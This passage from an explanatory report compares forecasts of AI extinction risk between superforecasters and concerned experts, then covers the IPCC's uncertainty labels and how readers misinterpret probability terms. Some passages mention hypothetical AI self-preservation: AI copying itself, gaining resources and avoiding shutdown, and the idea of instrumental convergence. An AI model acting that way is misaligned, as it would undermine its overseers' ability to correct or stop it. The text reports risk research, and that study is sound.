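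Some readers of the 2022 results suspected that the superforecasters had not properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. In the new study, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. The concerned group knew that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and would need many things to go wrong in a short time. Sceptics knew that the concerned group worries that nobody can yet make advanced AI reliably pursue human goals, and that competition discourages caution. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and listing arguments is a fairly shallow test of understanding. But 80 hours of work moved the median sceptic by only 0.02 percentage points, so unfamiliarity seems unlikely to have been the main problem.

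Debate in the 2022 tournament had looked slightly more productive. Between the first private forecasts and the last ones, the AI experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on this convergence, since news during the tournament may have caused some of it.

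**Different expectations for the next few years.** If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would do by 2030, their estimates of the risk should converge once they knew what it had done. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's mind) and forecast the most promising ones. They also estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe if each event happened, and the researchers calculated the probability each person's answers implied if it did not. The table shows group medians.

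| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Catastrophe risk if it happens: concerned / sceptics | Catastrophe risk if not: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
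| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| Progress towards technologies that could kill everyone | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| Economic growth above 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | 19.8% / 0.10% |

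The question in the first row was expected to bring the sceptics and the concerned participants closest together. It was about a finding by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or by a similar organisation. The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated how far apart each pair expected to be after learning the answer. For the median pair, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

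Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold after a positive finding, but they think such a finding is very unlikely. The groups also react to different things. If alignment researchers changed their minds, the concerned group's estimates would change a lot and the median sceptic's would not change. Sceptics would respond most to other superforecasters.

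This result is limited because participants judged one event at a time, and several surprises together might close more of the gap than any single one. The two sides may also picture different events when they read the same question. For example, if the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine an AI defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine one that barely meets the criteria.

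Even careful forecasters gave unstable answers about some of these events. In forecasts made in about ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first. With about an hour to answer a more rigorous version of the question, the median was 17%, below the group's estimate without such incidents. So it is unclear whether this group thinks such disasters would be a bad sign or would frighten people into acting in time.

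Most of the questions run to 2030, and the institute does not seem to have announced that any has resolved. One probably has, depending on its exact criteria, because AI systems have since solved well-known open problems in mathematics. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, and it should barely change either group's view of the risk. The groups disagree much more about whether evidence of misalignment will appear by 2030 (40% against 1%) and whether governments will require tests before companies release AI models (80% against 10%). The answers will show which group understood the next few years better, even if they settle little about 2100.

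**The two groups disagreed about AI's long-run effects.** Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

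The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. But this question covered more outcomes as well as more time. It counted extinction through AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. Another question kept the 2100 deadline but was about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years. The median forecasts were 32% for the concerned and 1% for the sceptics, so most of the disagreement remained even when events with many survivors counted. The longer period therefore probably accounts for much of the agreement. The sceptics' low figures for this century don't mean that they expect AI to be safe. One of them said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and a steady risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would come to about 2.7% by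 2100.

One reason is that the two groups hold different worldviews. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. These starting points are hard to test with a question about 2030, because they are partly views about what should count as evidence.

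*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation for why forecasts moved so little in the 2022 tournament: people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will ever check their forecast. It reports that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The forecasts could also be explained without this bias, because someone who expects progress to accelerate will make ordinary forecasts for the first few years, when an exponential curve looks almost flat.

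### Does knowledge raise concern?

Sceptics may disagree only because they know less about the arguments, in which case teaching would close the gap. The main evidence for this idea comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers.

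Field describes two outlooks. In one, AI is a controllable tool that people can always switch off, future AI will have no goals of its own, and the risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Field infers these outlooks from a survey in which experts who agreed with one statement tended to agree with others from the same outlook. The correlations shown are mostly modest (around 0.2 to 0.3), so many experts must hold some views from each. Because the survey measured agreement with statements and did not ask for probabilities of extinction, it cannot show how much of the numerical gap the two outlooks explain.

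Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The remaining 16% or so presumably knew a little. The abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the idea, which is too low.

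People who knew the safety concepts were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with agreement with the same statement, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. That familiarity had almost no correlation with believing that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, a view held by 77% of all respondents.

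Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The same correlation would appear if people who were already worried sought out the research. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, which people rarely join without already being interested in the problem. They made up only about ten of the 111 respondents but could still account for part of the correlation. A good check would be to see whether it holds among the academics alone.

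Experiments are better evidence than correlations here, and they give the knowledge explanation little support. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about dangerous technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. A five-minute reading is a weak form of teaching, so this result alone proves little. The adversarial collaboration was a much stronger form, but the sceptics in it hardly changed their minds either. They had already rejected the arguments once, though, so an AI researcher who has never heard the arguments might react differently.

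One result from the 2022 tournament even points the other way, because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth for predicting others' forecasts put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Participants who understood the other side should have been better at these predictions, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do. Since most participants gave low numbers, anyone with a low number who made that assumption would have scored well without understanding anybody's arguments.

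The most likely explanation is that the link arises mainly because people who are already concerned seek out the literature, though reading it also increases concern to some extent. A proper test would randomly assign AI researchers with no settled view to either a full course on AI extinction risk or a different course, then compare the two groups' estimates.

### How much of the gap could better questions remove?

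Surveys vary in their definitions, deadlines and formats, so better questions could remove a good deal of the difference between their results. Better questions would do much less to reduce disagreement between people who already share a definition. In the adversarial collaboration, the best near-term question was expected to close about a twentieth of the gap. The thousand-year question produced closer answers, but it was about something else and didn't reduce the disagreement about this century.

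Better ways of asking about small probabilities would probably help most at the bottom of the scale, where one sceptic's "one in a million" and another's "one in a thousand" may express much the same belief. Better questions would greatly change the ratios between people's estimates but barely change the gap in percentage points. If the median sceptic moved from 0.12% to 1%, the gap with the concerned group's 20% would only shrink from 19.9 to 19 points.

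The larger unknown is whether the concerned group's 20% depends on the percentage format. If using odds and a list of rare events lowered this group's estimates as much as it lowered the public's, its median would fall below one in a million and nearly the whole gap would disappear. Such a large shift seems unlikely for people who had thought about the question for years and could say how dozens of events would change their answer. But the test would be easy to run, and until somebody runs it on experts, the level of their estimates will be less certain than the disagreement between them.

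## How does the IPCC put uncertainty into words?

The IPCC uses likelihood terms to describe how probable an outcome is and confidence levels to describe how well founded a finding is. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" did not include a confidence level.

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first guidance on labels for uncertainty in 2000, for its Third Assessment Report. Moss recalls in *Reducing Doubt About Uncertainty* (2011) that they wanted to stop people from treating slight disagreements as pure speculation, and to find a way to turn individual judgements into a group position. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules that IPCC authors have followed since, including in the Sixth Assessment Report (2021 to 2023).

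### From evidence to confidence

Authors first grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also grade the agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. Evidence can include theory, data, models and expert judgement. It is most robust when several independent lines of evidence support the same finding, so five studies that share one climate model are weaker evidence than five independent studies.

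The grades for evidence and agreement form a grid of nine boxes. If evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors give a confidence level or a probability. If only one grade is at the top, they give a confidence level or a probability when they can, and otherwise publish the two grades ("robust evidence, medium agreement"). If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they publish only the grades. Mastrandrea and colleagues give no explicit rule for the other three boxes, such as medium evidence with medium agreement.

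The IPCC uses five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but no formula converts the grades for these into a confidence level, so two findings with the same grades can get different levels. The IPCC asks authors to report findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they are reporting them.

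Confidence levels are different from probabilities. In its 2007 report, the IPCC used dice as an example. People can have high confidence that rolling two sixes in a row is extremely unlikely (the chance is 1 in 36, or just under 3%). They can be just as confident that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to land heads.

### The likelihood scale

If authors have enough confidence and some basis for a probability, they can add a likelihood term. The basis may be statistics, model results or a survey of experts.

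| Term | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | standard |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | additional |
| Very likely | 90–100% | standard |
| Likely | 66–100% | standard |
| More likely than not | over 50% to 100% | additional |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | standard |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | standard |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | standard |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | additional |
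| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | standard |

The ranges overlap because all but one of them extend to 0% or 100%. An outcome with a probability of 0.5% is exceptionally unlikely, extremely unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely. "Unlikely" therefore sets only an upper limit, and readers who take it to mean "between 10% and 33%" are adding a lower limit that the scale does not include. (In the 2001 report on physical science, the ranges did not overlap, and "likely" meant 66% to 90%.) The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy. The scale has no term that distinguishes a chance of one in 200 from one in a billion.

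Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers to these words when authors have enough information to give a full distribution or a narrower range, such as 90% to 95%. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". A team with no idea whether something will happen should report its grades for evidence and agreement. The guidance arranges the options by how much the authors know:

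| What the authors can determine | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known or impossible to measure | evidence and agreement only, with no confidence level |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| The order of magnitude | confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range | a probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence only |
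| The probability of an event or outcome | a likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | the distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

The guidance is slightly inconsistent about whether authors can give a likelihood without high confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should be" high or very high when authors give the probability of an event. But elsewhere they let authors leave the confidence level unstated if it is high or very high, which implies that authors can publish a likelihood with lower confidence as long as they say so. The IPCC took this more permissive reading in its 2021 report, where a likelihood term implies at least high confidence unless the text indicates otherwise.

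Authors must also keep what the guidance calls a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind a finding, the assumptions it depends on, and how the team reconciled conflicting evidence. If one finding depends on another, the team should grade the two separately. For example, it could report high confidence about what would happen if an ice sheet collapsed and low confidence about whether it will collapse.

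Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution, the improbable outcomes at either end, because a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than the expected result. Authors should use numbers where possible and words otherwise. They also warn that groups of authors tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so each member should write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Experts also tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, the possibility that their whole picture of a system is incomplete or wrong.

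### A worked example: climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. In 2013 the IPCC said this warming was "likely" to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but gave no best estimate because different kinds of evidence supported different values.

By 2021 the IPCC could combine four kinds of evidence about climate sensitivity: physical understanding of processes such as cloud formation, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, the climates of the distant past, and patterns across climate models that link sensitivity to things scientists can observe. All four were now broadly consistent with a value near 3°C. Because the evidence was strong and agreement was good, the IPCC could report a best estimate and probability ranges.

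The evidence ruled out low values of climate sensitivity more firmly than high ones. The IPCC was virtually certain that sensitivity is above 1.5°C but could not rule out values above 5°C. The *Summary for Policymakers* gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. Its very likely range therefore runs from 2°C, with high confidence, to 5°C, with medium confidence.

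Up to about a third of the probability can lie outside the likely range, and up to about a tenth outside the very likely range. The "medium confidence" on the upper limit means that the authors were less sure where that limit belongs. This follows the permissive reading of the guidance, which seems better than a strict reading that would have forced the authors either to drop the upper limit or to claim more confidence than they had.

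### Uneven use

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. They have used the labels differently from the start. IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) records that in the 2007 report, the physical science group mostly used likelihood, the group on effects used both likelihood and confidence, and the group on limiting climate change graded only evidence and agreement.

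The definitions made it easy to mix confidence with likelihood. The 2007 report defined very high confidence as "at least 9 out of 10 chance" of being correct, which sounds much like "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues removed these numbers in 2010 and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability. The IPCC's 2021 literature review cites research showing that the shared rules made findings easier to compare across the three groups, although problems remained with subjective judgements and with findings that drew on several disciplines.

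IPCC authors don't fully separate the confidence and likelihood scales. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed them for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* and found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than other authors and followed it more often. When a likelihood term came with medium confidence, authors took it to cover a wider range of probabilities than when it came with high confidence. Weaker grounds usually justify wider ranges, but under the IPCC's rules "likely" always means 66% to 100%. Other readers probably adjust the range for confidence too, and lay readers misread the terms in further ways.

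A finding with only a confidence level may also leave readers wanting a probability that nobody has given. For example, the IPCC reported in 2021, with medium confidence, that the system of Atlantic currents that carries heat northwards will not collapse abruptly before 2100. A coastal planner can't tell from the word "medium" whether the chance of collapse is 5% or 30%.

Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the labels in the 2013 report on physical science and found that the average confidence level was medium and the average likelihood term was "likely" or "unlikely". They consider this language very cautious. A count of labels can't show that the language was too cautious for the evidence, because "medium" may have been the right word for many findings. The count also leaves out the most secure findings, which authors can state as facts without a label.

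Governments argue over the labels too. Their delegates approve each summary line by line, and O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, describes some using the rules as a bargaining tool in 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate, and argued against "dominant" because it was not an official term. Germany, by contrast, asked why faster warming over land than over the ocean was "virtually certain" and not simply a fact. The authors replied that natural variation could temporarily hide the difference. O'Reilly suspects that authors now use more labels partly because they expect such challenges. She also thinks the system sidelines knowledge that is hard to grade, such as small local studies and much of the interpretive social sciences.

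### The 2007 sea-level range

A well-known failure of the system came in 2007, when the IPCC's summary projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out the worst cases. The top of the range in the 2001 report had been nearly 90 centimetres, so readers comparing the two reports could have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

The upper limit had fallen partly because estimates for some processes had improved. But the new range also left out any further acceleration of the glaciers that carry ice from Greenland and Antarctica to the sea. Scientists had recently seen some of these glaciers accelerate. After a large part of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke up in 2002, for example, the glaciers behind it began to flow faster. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this acceleration.

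The summary disclosed the omission, stating that larger values "cannot be excluded" and that understanding was too limited to put a number on the high end, as Grist reported. Under today's rules, this would still be a reasonable way to describe a process that nobody can quantify. But the headline range had to include some number for future acceleration, and leaving it out had the same effect as assuming it would be zero.

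Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (reprinted at length in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*) that when experts agree on the middle of a range but not on its extremes, a report that needs consensus will tend to publish the middle. Policy-makers then anchor on the published numbers. They also pointed out that the IPCC's 2001 summary gave a figure for a possible long-term contribution to sea-level rise from the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, but the 2007 summary did not mention that ice sheet. They argued that the IPCC could have used observations and surveys of experts where the models were inadequate.

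They also cited the precedent of ozone depletion. From 1974 on, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out most reactions on particle surfaces, which many researchers had discounted. In 1985 other scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the missing reactions turned out to explain it. Official assessments had generally played down this omission until the hole appeared.

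*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in *Science*, disputed the criticism. It called several of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The published caveats partly support the letter, because they show that the report's authors had not hidden the problem. But this defence doesn't answer the complaint about presentation. O'Reilly calls the note on the exclusion "a wispy, flagging gesture", and points out that a levee built for the middle of the range is very different from one built for the top.

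The range was too narrow because it came from models that lacked an important process. A single expert relying on those models could have made the same mistake, so the episode can't show that consensus always makes experts too optimistic. Consensus did add a reason not to print a rough guess beside the model results.

### Storylines for the worst cases

By 2021 the IPCC had a way to include such outcomes in its main findings. Its report on physical science acknowledges that the standard labels do not cover "deep uncertainty", when experts don't know or can't agree on how a system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible results. For these cases the report uses storylines. A storyline describes a physically consistent chain of events that could lead to a severe outcome, without requiring anyone to say how probable the chain is.

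The IPCC calls such outcomes "low-likelihood, high-impact". The name is slightly misleading because the category also includes outcomes whose probability is not well known. Readers may take "low-likelihood" as an estimate for those outcomes too, and be reassured without good reason.

Sea level is again the clearest example. For a future with very high emissions, the 2021 summary gives a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, with medium confidence. It adds that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 and five metres by 2150 cannot be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. These larger figures have low confidence and draw partly on a survey of ice-sheet experts. In the storyline behind them, floating ice shelves break up early, tall cliffs of exposed ice collapse under their own weight, and Greenland loses ice faster than expected.

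Unlike the 2007 summary, this one gives a number for the bad case. Someone designing a flood barrier can check whether it would survive a two-metre rise, or whether engineers could raise it later. The storyline is less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because that depends on how likely a two-metre rise is. Many outcomes "cannot be ruled out", but this one is worth including because scientists can describe the physical steps that would lead to it and look for early signs of them, such as ice shelves breaking up sooner than models predict.

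### The next assessment

The IPCC does not seem to have changed the scheme for its Seventh Assessment Report, which it is now preparing. In February it held two workshops to advise the report's leaders and authors on methods (IPCC, 2026). In *Background material*, a briefing for participants, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) still treat the 2010 guidance as the basis for confidence statements. The IPCC has not endorsed the briefing.

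They do suggest supplementing the guidance with GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate a body of evidence. Assessors using GRADE usually check for bias in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and selective publication by journals. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) argue that confidence levels often come from expert judgement and not from a process that others could repeat. They want authors to base confidence levels on systematic reviews, which search for and assess all the studies on a question by a stated method. Mastrandrea, the lead author of the existing guidance, is one of the paper's co-authors.

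Their framework is for studies of climate policies that governments have already tried, where there are results to compare. It would help authors much less with the collapse of ice cliffs, where the evidence is thin and the disagreement is about how the ice behaves.

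## What do readers take from uncertainty statements?

Most readers misread the probability words that the IPCC defines in its table, taking "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduces the error, but most readers in the largest study still misread the terms.

### Probability words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, readers estimated the probability its authors had in mind, and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also consult the IPCC's table of probability terms and their numerical ranges at any time. Two more groups saw a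 range beside every term. One of these groups saw the IPCC's ranges, and the other saw narrower ones. The table below shows the median best estimates.

| Term | IPCC meaning | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

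Without numbers in the sentence, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same value. Even when the sentence gave a range that stopped at 10%, readers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%. Overall, the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41% when the numbers were in the text. Access to the table helped much less. The share of readers' ranges that fell entirely inside the IPCC's was 6% without the table and 13.5% with it.

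The scale itself accounts for part of the pull towards the middle, because someone who misreads a term that means 0 to 10% has far more room to err upwards than downwards. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were also double negatives, which are hard to read, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

The result holds well beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a 2014 study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Readers saw eight IPCC sentences, and a random half also saw the numerical range after each probability term. In every sample, the public interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of those who saw only words understood the IPCC's meaning, compared with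 40% of those who also saw numbers.

Sixty percent of readers got a term wrong even though its definition was in the same sentence. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that people's own beliefs about the climate may have influenced their answers. The Illinois data only weakly support this idea, because readers' attitudes to climate change were not consistently related to their interpretations. But if Budescu is right, the problem could be worse for AI extinction, which some readers regard as science fiction.

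Another remedy is to redefine the probability range for each term to match how readers already use it. Budescu and others derived new ranges from the American sample's everyday usage and tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of readers' interpretations matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need for change, since policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the existing wording. That is weak evidence that they understood the wording, because a delegate who misunderstands "likely" has no reason to object to it.

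Literature reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses a word such as "likely" fairly consistently but that people differ from one another. One reader may take it to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, and people rarely notice these misunderstandings.

How readers interpret a probability word also depends on the outcome it describes. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites research in which readers gave the same word a higher probability when it described a severe outcome. In the Illinois study, participants gave "likely" higher numbers in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights", a vague event, than in one about a precise rise in sea level. AI "doom" is severe and vague, so readers may take "doom is very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the writer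 intended.

Many warnings about AI say only that extinction is "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe earlier research in which people's numbers for "possible" clustered near zero and near 50%. They also asked 19 language models to turn such words into numbers. The models put "possible" at 51% on average, compared with 37% for people, so someone who asks a chatbot what a warning means may get a higher number than another person would give.

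### Very small probabilities

Estimates of extinction risk are often below 1%, where readers need numbers to tell one estimate from another. Each number format has its own problem. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives three estimates of AI extinction by 2100 that are far apart:

| Estimate | Percentage | "1 in X" | Chances in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert | 3% | 1 in 33 | 30,000 |
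| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 1 in 263 | 3,800 |
| 5th percentile of all answers | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Readers have to count the zeros in small percentages and can easily confuse 0.0001% with 0.001%. "1 in X" avoids the zeros, but a larger X means a smaller risk, so readers have to reverse the order when comparing two estimates. The format may also make a risk feel bigger. The psychologist Stefania Pighin and colleagues found that people judged a chance to be higher when it was written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 200, than when it was written with a larger numerator, such as 5 in 1,000. Later work by Miroslav Sirota and colleagues suggested that the effect is real but small. A shared denominator, as in the last column, is probably best for showing how far apart two estimates are.

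Comparisons with familiar risks help people picture a small number, but the choice of comparison can affect how large the risk seems. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is more than 1,000 times a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning, if that chance is 1 in 300,000, and about the same as the chance of tossing eight heads in a row. Both comparisons are accurate, but the first makes the risk sound large and the second makes it sound like a curiosity. The lightning comparison also compares a danger to one person with a danger to everyone. When the Forecasting Research Institute gave members of the public a list of mostly rare events, their estimates of extinction risk fell enormously. They were making estimates rather than reading them, but a writer's choice of comparisons could plausibly influence readers in a similar way.

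### Ranges, caveats and trust

Scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. The loss seems small when they give a numerical range, and larger when they only say they are unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

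In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone in the unemployment group read an official estimate of 1,484,000. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

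In pooled data from the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The caveat also lowered trust in the source by 0.21, while the range hardly changed it.

Readers reacted more to the presence and form of the uncertainty than to its size. In the second experiment, people who read "slightly higher or lower" saw the figure as about as uncertain as those who read "a lot higher or lower". Doubling the width of the numerical range also made little difference. These results cast doubt on the obvious explanation, that a caveat without numbers leaves readers free to imagine a huge error.

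In the third experiment, a range without a central figure significantly reduced trust, and so did "±99,000", but "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust because readers didn't notice any uncertainty in it.

The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw only 3.9% did, but they trusted the number and the statisticians just as much. An earlier experiment used immigration figures to see whether a contested topic would change the result. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

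These results are encouraging for anyone who publishes a range, but they come from official statistics about the past and present. An estimate of AI extinction risk is a forecast with no measurement behind it. The ranges quoted for it also usually show how much experts disagree, whereas the ranges in the official statistics gave the margin of error of a single estimate.

### Disagreement among experts

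Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication. They found that technical uncertainty, such as error ranges and probabilities, usually had either no effect or a positive effect on audiences. Disagreement between experts tended to have negative effects, for instance on how credible people found the science.

Readers have a sensible reason to treat disagreement among experts differently from an error range. Experts can all do good work and still report an error range, but if one says 0.1% and another says 20%, at least one of them seems to have misjudged the problem. Readers then have to decide whom to believe, usually without the knowledge to do so. They may choose the expert whose answer they already liked, or conclude that nobody knows anything. A statement of consensus lets them accept the experts' view without having to choose between experts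 or follow the argument.

A writer can accidentally suggest that experts disagree. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people on negative phrases such as "unlikely" and positive ones such as "a small possibility". In one experiment, 481 British residents took "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean similar probabilities (24% and 19% on average). But 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

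People often use "unlikely" to contradict someone, which may be why it sounds like dissent. Readers also associate it with more extreme outcomes than "a small possibility". When Juanchich and colleagues showed people a graph of projected sea levels and asked which rise was "unlikely", 60% chose a value that no model had produced. Only 11% chose such a value when the phrase was "a small possibility".

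The effect on perceived consensus was large for a headline about rising temperatures in Australia (1.17 standard deviations) and small for one about falling rainfall in Africa (0.21). Readers also inferred more agreement from a numerical range of 10% to 33% than from "unlikely", which is another reason to print numbers. The wording did not change how worried people were in that experiment, so a positive phrase need not be more alarming.

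A writer who says that experts consider human extinction from AI "unlikely" may give readers the impression that experts disagree about whether it could happen at all, when they mostly disagree about how probable it is. Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, a probability above zero.

Consensus statements can hide disagreement about the size of the risk. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same sentence. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign the statement,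 because it is about priorities and doesn't include a probability.

False balance is the mistake of presenting a small minority's view as if half of the experts held it. Reporting the true numbers does not fully prevent this from misleading readers. The psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts took each side on various issues, and also showed some participants a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts strongly agreed from issues on which they were split.

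A two-sided debate about AI can be fair or misleading depending on who takes part. In the 2023 survey, about as many AI authors put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5% as put it at 10% or more. A debate between one person from each group would represent the field reasonably well. But the average answer was 9%, so at most a tenth of respondents can have answered 90% or more. An equal debate between a sceptic and someone nearly certain of such outcomes would badly exaggerate how common near-certainty is.

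Whether a view counts as fringe also depends on which experts the writer includes. An estimate of 10% is far above what the typical superforecaster gave in 2022, but below the median among the AI safety leaders who answered in 2026. A reader who learns only that "experts are divided" can't tell which experts the writer means or how many hold each view. Writers would avoid most of this problem by naming a group and reporting what share of its members gave estimates above and below a stated threshold.

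### Experiments on AI risk

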